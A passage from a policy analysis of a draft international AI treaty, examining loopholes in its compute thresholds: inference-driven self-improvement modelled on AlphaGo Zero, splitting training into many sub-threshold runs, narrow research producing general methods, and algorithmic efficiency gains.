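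A reasonable compromise would count inference that an operator performs to supply a planned run, and exempt data published before the agreement. Article IV already requires operators to disclose the training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could ask where it came from. For smaller runs, inspectors would have to find the inference itself. Logs of declared work could help, since a facility that generates billions of tokens without sending them to customers is probably storing them for training.

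### Repeating the cycle

Ord considers two ways to use inference during training. First, a company could generate better data for its next pre-training run, which he thinks would mainly let the old pattern of ever-larger runs continue. The draft's training limit would still stop that pattern. He worries more about the second, in which a model could improve repeatedly by learning from its own slower, more careful work.

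His example is AlphaGo Zero, the program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go in 2017:

1. **Play.** The model played 25,000 games against itself, using a search program to look many moves ahead. Searching took thousands of calls to the model but produced much better moves than its first guess.
2. **Learn.** Training adjusted the model to predict the moves that the search had favoured and which player had won.
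3. **Repeat.** The improved model guided a new search, which produced still better moves.

After 72 hours, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 4.9 million games, played in 196 rounds of 25,000. Its rating with search was then 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its rating was 3,055, roughly the level of a professional.

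It is unclear whether this would work for language models. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, which most questions lack. Ord warns that progress might stop early, be limited to areas such as mathematics and programming, or require a larger model each time. Training a model repeatedly on its own output can also make its answers less varied. *It's All Training* tries to avoid this by basing its synthetic text on encyclopedia articles.

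All 196 rounds of AlphaGo Zero would probably count as one run under the draft, because the draft's definition includes self-play. A language-model developer could make the connection between runs harder to see by training for just under 10^22 FLOP, releasing the result as a product, collecting its best answers for several months and then training again on those answers. As with the hospital's monthly training, the draft does not specify whether such runs count together. Adding up all training on a model and its distilled descendants would close this loophole, though small runs outside inspected facilities would remain hard to find.

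### Hundreds of exempt runs a day

Article IV(3) exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP from approval, without limiting their number. A facility with 100,000 H100s performs about 10^20 FLOP/s under the draft's assumptions, so it could complete:

10^20 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ÷ 10^22 FLOP = 864 runs a day

Allowing for short breaks between runs, that is about 850 runs a day just under the Monitored Threshold. Together, each day's runs would use more than eight times the Strict Threshold.

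Hundreds of small models are not equivalent to one large model, but an operator could train one model in many short runs, join separately trained specialist models, or compare methods before a larger run. Comparisons take a lot of computation. Experiments, failed runs and other development took 82% of the GPU time for Olmo 3, not counting data generation, so a limit on the final runs would not have covered most of that time.

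Inspectors verifying compliance under Article VII would notice 850 training runs a day, because they monitor the facility continuously. But they would have no clear grounds to stop the runs, since each would be legal on its own and inspectors would have to show that several belonged together. The draft's clause on large-scale hyperparameter searches would help if the runs were meant to compare settings.

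Article VIII applies to research of any size, but using a known method is not research, so the article would not clearly cover repeated training with old methods. Small training runs that feed stronger models could therefore fall outside both articles.

A cap on total training computation would address it directly. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, considers limiting how many operations a researcher or company may use in a given period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft.

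A cap on each company would encourage operators to set up more companies. A cap on each facility would be unfair to shared facilities, since 40 projects the size of the hospital's fine-tuning would use up a monthly allowance of 10^23 FLOP. Compliance would also be difficult to measure, because in a facility with 100,000 H100s, a 1% accounting error over one day is about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly the whole allowance.

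Inspectors could avoid most of this accounting by reserving a fixed group of chips for training and treating any sign of training elsewhere in the facility as a violation. At the speed the draft assumes, about 39 H100s perform 10^23 FLOP in a month. Customers would have to queue for the reserved chips, and inspectors would still need to add up the runs on each model, because 39 chips working on one model could pass the Strict Threshold within a year.

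### How narrow work produces general methods

A narrow project can also contribute a method instead of data. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimated the computation behind the experiments that introduced them. Several began in work on a single task:

| Method | What it does | Main early test | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
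| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | Translation | 9.0 × 10^18 | 9 minutes |
| AdamW | Decides how much to change each parameter | Image recognition | 1.8 × 10^19 | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | Relates each token to the others | Translation | 4.0 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |

These methods spread because they do not depend on what the data mean. AdamW adjusts a parameter the same way whether the model is learning about cats or grammar. A reviewer applying Article VIII in 2016 would probably have classed translation research as application-specific work, which the draft encourages.

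Permitted inference can improve training too. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write programs and automatic tests to select the best ones. It sped up a key calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. It also simplified a circuit for a future Google AI chip and found new results in mathematics. An operator could present such a system as a tool for mathematicians and later use it to speed up training code.

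Supporters of the draft can reply that the Whitelist would keep new optimisers and architectures out of runs above 10^22 FLOP until both superpowers accepted them. That would be a substantial obstacle, but smaller runs could use the new methods immediately.

The Whitelist is also hard to apply to some improvements, because inspectors would have to decide whether a faster program for an approved method was a new technique. FlashAttention, for example, performs an existing calculation faster and gives a mathematically identical result. A quarter of Barnett's 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations to develop, and these include other faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

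A strict list could greatly hinder science. A list frozen in 2016 would not have included the transformer, which later protein models such as ESM3 depend on. Even if somebody had invented the transformer anyway, biologists would have needed both superpowers' agreement to use it in a model as large as ESM3.

Barnett finds that limits on computation alone would have ruled out only about half of the inventions in his catalogue, whether the cap was eight H100s or the computation used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He counts only published experiments, so he misses failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed a method worked at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would probably have used their chips more carefully.

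Caps may become more effective. Among improvements that took significant computation, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be around the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

### What efficiency gains do to a fixed limit

If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall 81-fold in four years. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then match a run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is 27 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

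The threefold estimate dates from 2024, and small changes in the rate make a large difference. After four years, the same run would match 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP if the rate were twofold a year and about 6 × 10^26 if it were fivefold. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which suggests that the recent rate may be higher. But that figure reflects everything the company does to improve its models, so it is not a new estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

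Only some of these gains would come from permitted work in inspected facilities. About half of Barnett's improvements needed no more than eight H100s, half the number the draft leaves uninspected. If every improvement contributed equally and researchers with small clusters ignored Article VIII, their work alone would multiply efficiency by √3 (about 1.7) each year, or by nine over four years. Research in inspected facilities would supply the other factor of nine.

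This is a crude division, since the transformer mattered far more than most of the other 35 methods. But it suggests that even a complete halt to training in inspected facilities might only halve the rate of progress, measured in orders of magnitude. Any further slowdown would depend on whether states could enforce the research ban elsewhere.

The Coalition Technical Body could lower the Strict Threshold to offset these gains. An 81-fold gain would require a limit of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in nine days. New models the size of ESMC 6B or the smaller Evo 2 would then need an exemption. If the gain were only ninefold, a limit of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough. Sixteen H100s would need 81 days to reach it, and biologists could still train a model the size of the smaller Evo 2.
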